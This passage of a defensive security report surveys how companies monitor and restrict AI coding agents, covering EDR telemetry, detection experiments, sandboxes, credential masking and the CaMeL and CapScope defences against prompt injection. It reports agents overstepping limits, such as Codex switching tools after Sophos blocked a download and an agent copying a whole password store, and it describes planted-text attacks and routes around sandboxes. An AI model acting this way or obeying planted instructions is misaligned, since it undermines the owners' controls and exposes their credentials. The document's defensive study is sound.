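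Palo Alto Networks bought Koi, which makes security software for AI agents and their add-ons, for about $400 million in February 2026, according to Wermuth's *Agentic Endpoint Security*. Lee Klarich, Palo Alto Networks' chief product officer, said at the time that agents "operate entirely outside the view of traditional security controls". In August 2026, the company published *Your EDR is Blind to the Agentic Frontier*, which describes a "structural blind spot" and offers agentic endpoint security as the remedy.

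Other security companies agree. According to daily.dev, Check Point's Oded Vanunu argued in the RSA Conference talk mentioned earlier that coding tools are invisible to EDR because they need broad file access and high privileges. SentinelOne's product chief, Chris Corde, said in October that companies that don't monitor agents are "flying blind", as Alspach (2026) reports in *SentinelOne's Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is 'Flying Blind'*. SentinelOne had announced a product for monitoring agents the week before.

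Sophos, which also sells EDR, disagrees. Its *When AI agents look like attackers* describes agents that set off existing rules on customers' computers, and concludes that those protections are "working exactly as designed". *Chasing AI Won't Save You From Ignoring Endpoint Security*, which the research firm Forrester wrote after the 2026 Black Hat conference, warns that companies are neglecting ordinary precautions such as application control, which lets only approved programs run.

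Much of the disagreement is about what it means to "see" an agent. EDR records the commands an agent runs, so Klarich is wrong to say "entirely". Vanunu's reasoning has a similar problem, because broad access can make a program's actions look permitted but doesn't hide them from EDR. But EDR normally has no record of what the user asked for or what text the agent had read, so it may be unable to tell whether an action was part of the job. Forrester accepts this point, noting that monitoring tools classified many of the unexpected actions in recent agent incidents as normal because the agents were using access they legitimately had.

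### What agentic endpoint security products do

Koi's product first lists the agents, models, MCP servers, skills and extensions on each computer. According to Palo Alto Networks' *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security* (2026), Koi uses a language model to classify unfamiliar software because a fixed list of known agents would miss new ones. Koi also flags sessions in which an employee has signed in to Claude Code, Cursor, Codex or Google's Antigravity with a personal account. A list of installed programs would not reveal this, because the company may have approved the program.

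The product also checks add-ons by comparing the stated purpose of an extension or plugin with what its code, permissions and instructions allow. While an agent is running, an administrator's rules can block a shell command, file access, MCP tool or network request, or pause the agent until the user approves. The agent's chat window shows the user the reason for a block. The product can also remove dangerous Claude Code plugins and npm packages that it finds already installed.

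These functions address gaps. For example, discovery could have found the MCP server that SANDWORM_MODE hid in developers' settings. The value of checks before installation is harder to judge because it depends on how quickly the vendor recognises a new threat, and there may be little time. Grafana Labs' build machines ran the TanStack malware about a minute after its release.

There seems to be no published independent test of any product in this category. On its product page, *Cortex Agentic Endpoint Security*, Palo Alto Networks promises to stop malicious actions and prompt injections "instantly" but cites no test. The page gives figures for past attacks, such as 400 infected packages in one campaign, but not for the share of attacks the product stops or how often it interrupts legitimate work. A useful test would run the same attacks and ordinary development tasks on computers with EDR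 alone and on computers with both EDR and a product of this kind.

Wermuth works for Safety, which sells a competing product, and argues that the category is too narrow because a developer can install a malicious extension without any agent. The Nx Console theft supports this. Wermuth also points out that monitoring software protects only the computers it is installed on, which may leave out contractors' laptops. Safety instead distributes its protection through the company's device-management system, which also reaches only enrolled devices.

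The new category is already merging with ordinary EDR. Palo Alto Networks combined the two in one product on 19 October 2026, according to Frontier's *Palo Alto Networks Unveils Cortex XDR One* (2026). Microsoft's EDR product, Defender, can now detect up to 60 types of agent, including Claude Code and Codex, according to Owen's *What Microsoft's Guardian Agents mean for your AI agents* (2026). Companies may therefore get some of these functions through an update to software they already own.

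### A week of Sophos's Windows records

The best public evidence that EDR reacts to agents is seven days of Sophos records from June 2026. Sophos counted the Windows computers on which a program started by an AI agent, directly or through other programs, had triggered one of its behavioural rules. It grouped the rules by the attacker tactic they are meant to catch.

Among rules that block an action, 56.2% of hits were for credential access and 28.8% were for execution, which means running suspicious commands and programs. Another 4.1% came from a protection that Sophos turns on when a computer seems to be under attack. In every such case that Sophos examined, an agent had tried to run a little-known program that did not appear malicious. Among rules that only record an action, 38.5% of hits were for evading detection and 34.0% were for communication of the kind attackers use to control a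 computer remotely.

One rule, which blocks programs that decrypt logins stored by the browser, produced 42.6% of the credential-access hits. Some of these may come from GStack, a widely used skill pack that decrypts such data so that an agent can operate a browser for the user. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but still thinks the rule should block it, because password-stealing malware does the same thing.

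In another case, Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official website. It used a tool built into Windows that attackers often misuse for downloads, and Sophos blocked the attempt. Codex tried several variations over the next ten minutes, then switched to another built-in tool, which Sophos also blocked. The file was legitimate, and nobody had told the agent to use those tools. Sophos notes that trying a new method after being blocked once distinguished a human attacker from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

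Sophos could not explain every case. In one, Cursor tried to place a script in the Windows startup folder, where it would run automatically, and the rule blocked it. The records did not include the script's contents, but its file name suggested an ordinary application.

The percentages are shares of hits. Sophos does not report how many computers ran agents or how many of those triggered a rule, so 56.2% doesn't mean that most agents try to read passwords. The records cover one week and one vendor's customers, and Sophos calls them a "first-pass, short signal dump". They show that EDR can detect and block some of what agents do, but they contain no known attack on an agent, so they can't show how many such attacks EDR would catch.

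### One set of records with two explanations

EDR can record a lot of activity without establishing what happened, as one case shows. Elastic, another maker of security software, investigated a developer's Mac on which Claude Code had been running in July 2026. Some sessions used a setting that lets the agent skip approval prompts.

On 23 July, shells running under Claude Code repeatedly tried a web address until it responded, logged in with a username and password, and downloaded spending figures. The address belonged to a free tunnel service, which makes a program on a laptop reachable from the internet without changing the firewall. The session also opened a tunnel through Cloudflare. It then installed LaunchAgents (settings files that make macOS start programs automatically) to keep the tunnels running after a restart. One LaunchAgent checked every minute that the public address still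 worked.

Elastic concluded that the records fit two explanations. An intruder with a stolen password might have done all of this to keep a hidden way into the computer, or a developer might have asked Claude Code to make a private business dashboard available remotely and keep it online.

One detection rule flagged the LaunchAgents because an AI tool had installed them, and others flagged the connections to the tunnel services. No single rule covered the whole sequence, and Elastic's analysts pieced it together from separate alerts. A reputation service had flagged the tunnel provider's domain, but this didn't help much because both attackers and developers use tunnel services.

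Elastic advises companies not to close serious alerts automatically just because Claude Code or Cursor started the program. That makes sense even if the harmless explanation is correct, because the developer had still exposed an administration page to the internet and put its password in a command line. Exempting everything a trusted agent starts would also be risky, since an attacker who steers the agent with planted text would get the same exemption.

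### Why most alerts about agents are false alarms

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity, so a detector with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) credits Stefan Axelsson with working out its consequences for intrusion detection.

Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a month and attackers have taken control of ten of them. A detector flags 90% of the attacks and 1% of the ordinary sessions. All these numbers are illustrative, not measured. If p is the share of sessions that are attacks, d is the share of attacks the detector flags and f is the share of ordinary sessions it flags, the share of alerts that are real is:

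pd / (pd + (1 − p)f) = (0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.9%

The company would get nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones a month. If an analyst spent ten minutes on each, reviewing them all would take about 168 hours, roughly a full-time job. The table shows how two improvements would change these numbers.

| Illustrative detector | Attacks flagged | Ordinary sessions flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
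|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 90% of attacks and 1% of ordinary sessions | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Flags every attack and 1% of ordinary sessions | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Flags 90% of attacks and 0.01% of ordinary sessions | 9 | 10 | 47% |

Cutting false alarms by a factor of 100 makes about half the alerts worth investigating, while catching every attack barely helps the analyst. Vendors that advertise only their detection rate therefore leave out the false alarm rate, which matters most for the analyst's workload.

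Real figures are similarly lopsided. In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Fishbein (2026) analysed 16.9 million alerts from customers of Intezer, which sells automated alert triage. About 73,000 of them (0.43%) involved AI tools. Of these, 94.1% were harmless activity, 5.8% were risky behaviour without an attacker, and 0.02% were real attacks, which would be about 15 alerts. None of the attacks was caused by a company's own agent. The ones Fishbein describes were mostly phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait.

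Many of the false alarms came from rules written before coding agents existed. For example, the genuine installer for Claude's desktop application set off a ransomware alert at several companies. For all but one of the noisiest rules, 77% to 99% of the AI-related alerts were benign. The exception was a rule that often fired on agents running with approval prompts switched off, and only 37% of its AI-related alerts were benign.

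The risky behaviour may deserve more attention than its small share suggests. One agent copied every secret in a Mac's password store to a temporary file because it needed a single token. Another opened a tunnel from the laptop to the public internet. EDR could record both actions, but an analyst might easily miss them among the false alarms. AI-related alerts increased almost eightfold between February and June 2026, so the workload is growing.

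These figures cover only alerts, so they leave out any attack that didn't trigger one. Intezer classified the alerts itself, and its system closed 81.7% of the AI-related ones without a person seeing them. An attack that looked like normal agent work could be among the 94.1%.

Security companies reduce false alarms by combining several weak signals before alerting anyone. Sophos describes a two-week period in which successive filters reduced 11.8 trillion events to 81,573 serious alerts, or one for every 145 million events. These alerts included a real attack by password-stealing malware. The example shows that filtering can make the volume manageable, but not how many real attacks the filters discarded.

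### Behavioural twins

A company that wants to find unapproved agents has to distinguish agents from ordinary programs that behave the same way. Canale and Soulis call two programs "behavioural twins" if they have the same observable behaviour but different identities. Behaviour includes which programs start which others, and the number and timing of network connections. Identity includes the name of the software and the service it connects to.

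One pair of tests in their experiment used the same Python script with two different remote services. The script kept an encrypted connection open, contacted the service every five seconds and sent harmless commands to a shell. One version contacted Anthropic's API, which programs use to access Claude, and the other contacted the public index of Python packages.

A detector that uses only behaviour must give the same answer for two programs that behave identically. If one is an agent and the other is an ordinary script, the detector either misses the agent or wrongly flags the script. More training data or better tuning cannot help it tell them apart.

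Canale and Soulis acknowledge that real programs are rarely exactly alike. Language models send their answers in small pieces, and an agent tends to run a command just after an answer ends. A detector that measured this timing might distinguish many agents from ordinary scripts. Identifying the remote service is simpler, though, and gives an analyst a reason for the detection that they can check.

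### Testing Agent Detector

Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source Windows program that looks for this kind of identity. It checks whether a program is connected to a known AI service and whether that program has also started a shell. It reads settings files, lists of installed software and Windows's records of recently used programs. It does not read prompts or block anything. When it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the employee a notice about company policy.

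The November 2026 test used 12 synthetic agents, three AI components and nine benign workloads. The synthetic agents imitated the activity of real ones but sent invalid keys to the AI services, so no model responded. The components were AI software that could not act as an agent on its own, such as an MCP server. The benign workloads included three behavioural twins and ordinary jobs such as `npm install`.

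The researchers ran the whole set on one workstation, five times with standard-user permissions and five times with administrator permissions. The table gives the standard-user results and counts a program as flagged if it was flagged in at least three of the five runs.

| Detection method | Agents flagged, of 12 | Benign workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| List of known program names | 0 | 0 |
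| Script interpreter with an encrypted connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with an encrypted connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`, as expected from the argument. Agent Detector flagged none of them because they weren't connected to an AI service. It found all three components and, with administrator permissions, 11 of the 12 agents. It missed one agent that made only brief connections, because every scan happened to fall between them.

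The perfect score leaves out three harder cases that Canale and Soulis tested separately, all of which Agent Detector missed:

- An agent that ran for five seconds had finished before the scan. Windows may record that Python ran, but not that the script was an agent.
- An agent reached its model through an undeclared relay, a server that passes requests on under an unfamiliar address. Both behavioural rules caught this one, though they would also have flagged a harmless twin.
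- An agent ran inside WSL 2, a Linux virtual machine that many developers use on Windows. Its programs and connections do not appear in the tables that the detector reads from Windows.

With these cases included, Agent Detector found 12 of 15 agents.

The timing of the main test also favoured Agent Detector, which scanned within seconds of an agent's start but in normal use scans once an hour. Many AI services share network addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector works out which service a program is using from Windows's temporary list of recently looked-up web names. In a separate experiment with four such services, it could not identify any connection that had been open for more than 295 seconds, so an hourly scan would usually miss an agent that kept one connection open all afternoon. Anthropic publishes a range of addresses reserved for its API, which avoids this problem. Even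 then, an agent that connected intermittently appeared in only 15 of 40 scans at random times.

Canale and Soulis also corrected two faults after seeing earlier results on the same test, so the cases that revealed those faults were no longer a fair test. They say the test is too small to rank detectors and shows only where each kind of evidence fails. It supports their main point, that simple behavioural rules confuse agents with ordinary automation, but it doesn't reliably estimate how many agents the program would find across a company.

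Security software that detects a coding agent can still miss an attack on it. If text planted by an attacker takes over an approved copy of Claude Code, the program and the remote service stay the same. The hijacked session could even run the same upload command as a legitimate one. Identifying the program and service can't distinguish the two sessions, so an investigator would need to know what the developer requested.

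### What the agent's own logs add

Many coding agents keep a record of each session on the laptop. A full record would include the user's request, which shows what the agent was supposed to do. It would also include the agent's tool calls, which connect the request to the commands in the EDR records, and their results, which may contain the planted text that changed what the agent did. The record would also show whether a person approved each action or the agent ran it automatically.

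In Elastic's case, a request to "keep my dashboard online while I'm away" would have supported the harmless explanation. If the developer had asked only for a bug fix and the instructions to open a tunnel had come from a web page, an attack would have been much more likely.

*ADR* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) describes a system at Uber that uses these records. Every hour, a small program on each computer reads the session files stored by Cursor, Cline and Claude Code and reconstructs the user's prompts, the model's reasoning and the MCP tool calls. A fast language model flags anything suspicious, and a second model investigates using company policies, known attack methods and the tools' source code. If someone asks for a summary of a support ticket and the agent reads SSH keys and then contacts an outside server, the mismatch is visible in the session.

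Uber has run the system for more than ten months. It covers over 7,200 computers and processes more than 10,000 sessions a day. Its main result in daily use has been finding hundreds of credentials that had accidentally left the company's network. Because the system reads logs only once an hour, it cannot stop such leaks as they happen, and Uber then added a check that does.

The evidence on attacks comes mostly from the team's own benchmark of 42 malicious and 260 harmless tasks. The system caught 67% of the attacks and raised no false alarms. By the calculation used earlier for the browser experiment, zero false alarms in 260 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.4%, which could mean as many as 140 false alarms a day if daily sessions resembled the benchmark tasks. The result is promising for a system that reads agents' logs, but the benchmark was not an independent test.

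Some vendors instead use a network gateway, which intercepts the traffic between the agent and the model. The harness sends the results of its tool calls back to the model, so a gateway that can decrypt this traffic would see many of them. Corde's statement to Alspach that gateways cannot see what an agent does to the laptop's files is therefore too strong. A gateway would still miss what an install script does in the background, which EDR can record. Li and colleagues found gateways easier to build but less complete than reading the logs on each computer.

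Logs have gaps too, since a home-made script may not keep any. Each product also stores its sessions in its own format. An agent or malicious program running under the employee's account may be able to edit or delete log files in that employee's folders, so an investigator would want a copy stored elsewhere. Li and colleagues also list the risk that an attacker's text ends up in the log and misleads a language model checking the log for attacks.

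### The cost to privacy

Sophos recommends treating prompts as a "first-class security log" because they can reveal planted instructions, data theft and misuse by employees. But prompts can also contain customers' data, unreleased code and private remarks that an employee would not put in a document. Copying every session to a central system also creates a new collection of secrets for an attacker to steal.

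Canale and Soulis chose not to collect prompts for this reason. Agent Detector records which tool someone uses and hides any passwords or keys it finds. They warn that hourly reports still add up to a timeline of when each employee uses an agent. Their design protects privacy better than Uber's, but it cannot show whether text from a stranger has taken over an approved agent.

European law limits how employers can monitor their employees. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for monitoring, must collect no more data than necessary and must inform its employees. Canale and Soulis think a company should assume that a program that runs hourly on every laptop requires a formal assessment of its effects on employees' rights. In France, companies with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council before they introduce such monitoring. These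 duties still apply if an employee clicks to accept a notice, because people can rarely refuse their employer freely.

A company could intrude less on employees' privacy by leaving full transcripts on the laptop and collecting only the tool calls and approvals centrally. An analyst would then open a transcript only after a serious alert, and the company would record who read it and why. But malware might delete the transcript before an analyst opens it. Automated checks would also have no access to the user's request, which Uber's system uses to detect when an agent is doing something nobody asked for.

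## Sandboxes, narrow credentials and capability checks

Monitors and models trained to resist attacks help only if they recognise an attack. Companies can also limit what an agent is able to do, so that a successful attack achieves less. Ordinary code enforces these limits by checking each action against a fixed rule, and a persuasive sentence in a README does not change the result of that check. Zed's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for a code editor with its own agent, says that the operating system blocks access to a restricted resource whatever instructions the agent follows.

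Rule files give no such protection. Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) classes instructions as advisory and counts only permission rules, sandboxes and operating-system isolation as enforced controls. The model may not follow a line in CLAUDE.md that forbids reading SSH keys, and security rules of this kind made little difference to attack success in the CIPR experiment. Permission rules are stronger, but they check the text of a command before it runs. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* calls its automatic approval rules "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", because a disguised command can get past them.

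### How a command sandbox works

A sandbox limits the running program instead of judging its text. When Claude Code's sandbox is on, a shell command goes through these steps, according to Anthropic:

1. The harness starts the command inside a boundary that the operating system enforces, using Seatbelt on macOS or a program called bubblewrap on Linux. Every program that the command starts is inside the same boundary.
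2. If the command tries to write a file, the operating system allows it only in the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added.
3. If the command tries to reach the internet, its only route is a proxy, a relay program that the harness runs outside the sandbox. The proxy compares the requested address with a list of permitted domains.

An install script inside an npm package runs under the same sandbox limits as the `npm install` command that started it. Anthropic's *Claude Code sandboxing* reports that users see far fewer permission prompts.

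The file and network limits depend on each other. A program that can read the developer's keys and connect anywhere can send the keys out. A program that can write anywhere can change a startup file, which later runs outside the sandbox with full network access.

Some files inside the project folder also need protection, because the agent reads its settings from them. Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from changing its settings files, its list of MCP servers or the project's Git hooks. Codex and Cursor protect similar files. This stops a command from rewriting the settings as in the IDEsaster attacks, but an agent's built-in editing tool is not a shell command and follows separate permission rules.

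Claude Code's sandbox also doesn't cover local MCP servers, hooks, or the tools that read files and fetch web pages, so a malicious local MCP server would still run with the developer's full access. Copilot's command-line program runs MCP servers inside its sandbox by default, according to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*.

### Containers, virtual machines and remote workspaces

A container or virtual machine can hold the whole agent, including its MCP servers and hooks. A container gives programs their own view of files and the network but shares the core of the computer's operating system. A virtual machine runs a separate operating system, which makes it harder for a program to escape. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* describes running the entire Claude Code process, or a single MCP server, in the kind of sandbox that Claude Code normally uses for commands, as a lighter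 option.

These arrangements protect what is outside the container but not what the developer puts in it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if Codex runs in a development container with its own sandbox off, a malicious project can steal anything inside the container, including Codex's login. It recommends this setup only for trusted projects.

A Git worktree is a second working copy of a project, which lets an agent edit without disturbing the developer's files. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* notes that a worktree separates code changes, not command or network access. Developers can easily mistake this separation for isolation. In VS Code's window for managing agents, Copilot sessions in a worktree always run tool calls without asking for confirmation, and a command in such a session can read the developer's keys unless a sandbox or container prevents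 it.

A remote workspace, such as the cloud version of Codex, runs the agent on another machine. Cursor's *Run Modes* says that each of its cloud agents has a dedicated machine and never asks the user to approve an action. Skipping approval is reasonable for mistakes that damage only the remote machine, but less so for changes that reach the company's repositories or release pipeline.

### What the main agents do by default

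Few employees change default settings, so a product's defaults matter more than its optional settings. The table covers agents that run on the developer's own machine and is based on their makers' documentation from June to November 2026.

| Agent | Command sandbox | Where sandboxed commands can write | Where they can connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off | Project and temporary folders | Nowhere until the user or a reviewing model approves an address |
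| Codex | On | Project and temporary folders | Nowhere |
| Cursor | On for commands that can work inside it | Project and temporary folders | A built-in list of package registries and developer sites |
| GitHub Copilot app | Off | Project folder | Anywhere |

Sandboxes differ in what they restrict. Turning on the sandbox in the Copilot app limits which files a command can change but doesn't restrict its internet access.

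Cursor's default list of allowed domains lets ordinary installs run without prompting the user, but it is broad. It includes GitHub and several cloud storage domains, such as cloudflarestorage.com, where anyone can rent space. A thief might be able to upload a stolen key to their own account on one of these services.

Reading is less restricted than writing. By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold keys. Cursor has the same default, but since October 2026 users have been able to require approval for reads outside the project.

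The products also differ when the sandbox cannot start, for example because a component is missing. By default, Claude Code then runs commands without the sandbox, whereas in the Copilot app the command fails. Claude Code also has no sandbox on Windows outside the Linux layer WSL 2. A company should test the sandbox on its own machines, which is fairly easy because a sandbox treats the same action the same way each time. An administrator can ask the agent to create a file in the home folder and see whether the operating system blocks it.

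### A misled agent tries to steal a key

Suppose Claude Code follows instructions in a README to run a script described as a check of the developer's set-up. The script reads an SSH key and sends it to an attacker's server. The sandbox is off by default, so nothing limits the script once the user or a reviewing model has approved it.

The table shows what happens with the sandbox on. In the last column, the company has also denied access to the key file, locked the list of permitted domains and disabled retries outside the sandbox.

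| Attempt | Sandbox on, no other changes | Stricter settings |
|---|---|---|
| The script reads the key | Succeeds | The operating system refuses |
| The script contacts the attacker's server | The proxy refuses unless the user or a reviewing model approves the address | The proxy refuses |
| The agent reruns the script outside the sandbox | Runs if the user, a reviewing model or an existing rule approves it | The harness refuses |
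| The agent opens the key with its own file-reading tool | Permission rules decide | Permission rules decide |

The first attempt succeeds because Claude Code has no built-in list of secrets to protect. Someone has to name each file and environment variable. The last row needs a separate permission rule because the sandbox does not cover the file-reading tool.

The retry exists for legitimate commands that fail inside the sandbox, but it can also remove the sandbox's protection without the developer noticing. If a developer has a rule that always allows `curl`, a program that sends web requests, the rule also approves `curl` commands outside the sandbox, and no approval prompt appears.

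The proxy normally allows or blocks a connection based on the address the program requests, without inspecting the encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to disguise its real destination, and that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can provide a way to send out stolen data.

### When the task needs the key and the network

An agent needs both the registry's token and a connection to the registry to publish a package, so blocking access to the token would prevent it from doing the job. Claude Code can instead mask the token by giving the command a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real token only in requests to approved addresses. If a malicious script sends the placeholder to an attacker, the real token isn't exposed.

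Copilot's command-line program masks Git and GitHub logins by default when its sandbox is on. For Git, a proxy supplies the real login only for the original server and repository path. Masking takes more work in Claude Code, where the proxy needs an experimental setting to decrypt the traffic. If a pattern meant to find the secret in a file matches nothing, Claude Code leaves the file readable by default, so a typo in the pattern could expose the secret.

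Even perfect masking does not prevent misuse of the token. Soldani describes masking as "a grant of use, not a redaction". A misled agent could publish a malicious version of the package, and the proxy would attach the real token to the request.

The harm that remains depends on what the credential permits. A token that can only read one repository cannot publish anything. Goel recommends such narrow tokens, along with "on-behalf-of" tokens, which give an agent no more access than the person it is working for. On-behalf-of tokens suit a shared company agent that can see more than some of its users can. They do little on a laptop, where the agent already has the employee's access. To give it less, the company has to create a separate, narrower credential for the agent. Goel notes that someone has to run a system for issuing tokens, and that tasks fail when a token permits too little.

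Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. In the Nx theft, the attacker was still using the contributor's GitHub token more than four days after stealing it. A token that expired after an hour would have ended that access the same day, though it would not have prevented the attacker's first use. Expiry would also have disabled the credential that Grafana Labs missed. However, malware that stays on the laptop can steal each new token.

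Goel's small experiment compared removing secrets with filtering out suspicious text. It used an agent built on GPT-5.1 and ran each scenario ten times without a defence and ten times with one. Removing secrets from the environment cut leaks from all ten runs to none. Filtering the content of project files cut leaks from nine runs to five, a difference that could be due to chance. With filtering, the agent also lost about 54 minutes to retries. Every task in both scenarios still succeeded.

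The first result is almost true by definition, because a command cannot leak a secret that is not there. It does show that those tasks never needed the secret, which may be true of much everyday work. Zero leaks in ten runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to 31%, so the experiment does not rule out leaks by the remaining routes.

### Settings that an employer can lock

A developer can turn off a sandbox unless the company's settings take priority. In Claude Code, an administrator can deliver managed settings through the company's device-management system or Anthropic's servers. These settings override the developer's and the project's. They can require the sandbox, prevent Claude Code from starting without it, and block commands from being retried outside the sandbox.

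With those settings in force, Claude Code also ignores any project settings that would loosen the sandbox, which matters because an attacker may control the project's files. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could re-enable retries even if the developer had disabled them in their own settings.

Some managed settings are lists, and developers can add their own entries to the company's unless a specific lock prevents it. Claude Code has such locks for network domains and readable folders, but none for the list of commands that run outside the sandbox, so a developer could exempt a program that the company expected the sandbox to cover. Managed settings also restrict the agent more than the employee, because developers can still run anything they like in an ordinary terminal.

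Other products have different gaps. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings reference* says an employer can block Copilot's bypass mode, in which the agent acts without asking, but a developer can still start the command-line program with `--allow-all-tools`. Codex can fetch an employer's requirements from OpenAI's servers, but OpenAI says that if the download fails and the laptop has no valid saved copy, Codex runs without them. A company that checks only whether it has published the policy could miss both problems.

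In July 2026, GitHub (2026) extended its managed settings to the Copilot app and cloud agent, so one policy file now covers several versions of the product. VS Code disables its Claude and Codex agents when Copilot's managed settings apply, because those settings would not control them.

OpenAI applies such controls when its own staff use Codex, according to its *Running Codex safely*. The company requires the sandbox, allows expected network destinations and requires approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar one. This shows that a company with many developers considers the limits workable, though OpenAI is also advertising its own product.

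### Why exceptions accumulate

Strict limits break ordinary tools. Docker, which runs containers, does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Most database programs cannot connect from inside it, even to a permitted address, because they ignore the sandbox's proxy. On a Mac, sandboxed Git cannot reach a server over SSH. The quickest fix is often to exempt the program from the sandbox.

A program exempted from the sandbox runs with the developer's full access, and the agent may be able to control what it does. For example, `docker compose` follows instructions in a file that is usually in the project folder. If a company exempts that command, a misled agent can write harmful instructions to the file from inside the sandbox and then run them outside it. Anthropic recommends allowing access to a single folder or address instead, where that is enough, but someone has to find out exactly what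 each tool needs.

A bug in the operating system, the proxy or the harness may let a program escape the sandbox. Anthropic says its sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary". For an untrusted project, a virtual machine without real credentials is safer.

### CaMeL: keeping untrusted text out of the plan

A sandbox applies the same limits to every command, whether the developer's request or a stranger's text led to it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a design that instead prevents untrusted text from choosing the agent's next step.

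Suppose someone asks an agent to find a meeting date in a colleague's email and add it to the calendar. One model receives only the request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the date and create the event. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the date. Separate software runs the program and records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before each action, it checks that record against a security policy. Planted text in the email could produce a wrong date, but it could not add a step that forwards the inbox to a stranger.

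The design makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, an agent completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. Someone also has to write the security policies.

The loss could be larger for programming. A coding agent often chooses its next command based on an error message, which is untrusted text, so the first model cannot write the whole plan in advance. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) points out that CaMeL's designers did not test it on coding agents.

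### CapScope: separate permissions for each agent

Bouras and colleagues built CapScope for coding systems in which a main agent hands parts of a task to sub-agents. CapScope lets the model read project files and change its plan, but sets limits in advance on what the model can do.

1. Before any agent opens a file, a separate model call receives the developer's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
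2. Ordinary code checks the prediction and stores it as a ceiling. Text that an agent reads later cannot raise the ceiling, though a user could approve an addition.
3. When the main agent creates a sub-agent, it requests permissions for it. The harness grants only those that fit under the ceiling.
4. Before each tool call, the harness checks the permissions of the particular agent that made the call.

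CapScope calls each permission a capability and writes it as a pair (e, φ). Here e is a type of action (read, write or execute), and φ is a test of its details, such as whether a path is inside the folder `src`. An agent may take an action of type t with details a only if it holds a capability for which:

e = t and φ(a) is true

A sub-agent can hold a capability only if the ceiling includes one of the same type that covers at least the same actions.

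The tests handle some common ways of evading them. CapScope follows symlinks to the real file before checking its path. It also splits compound commands, so permission to run the testing program `pytest` does not cover a second command joined to it.

The benefit of separate permissions is clearest when an attack looks like normal work. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix failing login tests. One sub-agent runs the tests and another edits the code. A poisoned test prints a false notice that a signing key has changed, with instructions to put a new key, which belongs to the attacker, in a source file. A single policy for the whole task has to allow edits to source files, or the agent couldn't fix the bug. Under CapScope, the sub-agent that reads the message can run tests but can't edit files, so the harness refuses the edit.

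### The 300-run test

The team tested five small Python projects, each with one bug. They planted the same instruction in five places in turn: the README, a rule file, a skill, a code comment and the test output. The instruction was to do something that could be legitimate in another task, such as running one of the project's own scripts. They compared four sets of permissions and ran every combination three times, for 75 runs per set.

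| Permissions | Runs in which the attack worked | Bugs fixed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

CapScope cut the attack success rate to 4% (three of 75 runs), from 44% under the best alternative. If the runs were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 1% to 11%, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. The model was still easy to mislead. It attempted the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the harness stopped it in nearly all of them.

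All three successful attacks came from the rule file. Bouras and colleagues explain that a sub-agent can receive wider permissions than its job needs, and that planted text can influence what the main agent requests for it. The ceiling limits the damage in both cases but does not prevent it.

The main drawback was slower runs. On average, they took more than twice as long as with no restrictions, although a few very long runs account for part of the increase. The median was 208 seconds. Agents often repeated an attack after the harness had blocked it, and five runs reached the 15-minute limit. A user who was present could have stopped the repeated attempts sooner.

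CapScope fixed four fewer bugs than the unrestricted agents, a difference that could be due to chance. In two of its seven failures, the predicted ceiling left out permission to edit the faulty code. In two others, the agent that ran the tests found the right fix, but the task never passed to an agent that could make it. The other three runs fixed the bug but ran out of time. Permissions would probably be missing more often on large projects, because it is harder to predict from file names what a long task will need.

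The test used one model, qwen3.5-flash, and the team chose attacks that resembled normal work. A list of forbidden actions was unlikely to stop those attacks, so the second row of the table does not show that such lists are useless against cruder ones, such as sending a key to an unknown server.

CapScope also does not control what an approved program does. If an agent may run `pytest`, any malicious code in the test files will run too, as in the CIPR experiment. CapScope does not protect secrets either, because its agents can search files outside their permitted folders. Bouras and colleagues therefore say it needs an operating-system sandbox around it. The sandbox would limit what the malicious test code could reach, while CapScope would limit which agent could edit the code.

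### What official guidance recommends

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supports this general approach. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which it published in December 2025, warns that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, because models do not separate instructions from data. It advises developers to limit the consequences with safeguards in ordinary code, for example by keeping powerful tools away from a model that is processing a stranger's email. This advice is based on expert reasoning about how models work, not on tests of the safeguards.

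*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST, the US standards agency, describes attacks on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AgentDojo test environment. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The model is now old, but the results support using limits that still work when a model fails. They do not show how much harm a sandbox or a narrower credential would prevent.

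## Approval prompts and automatic reviewers

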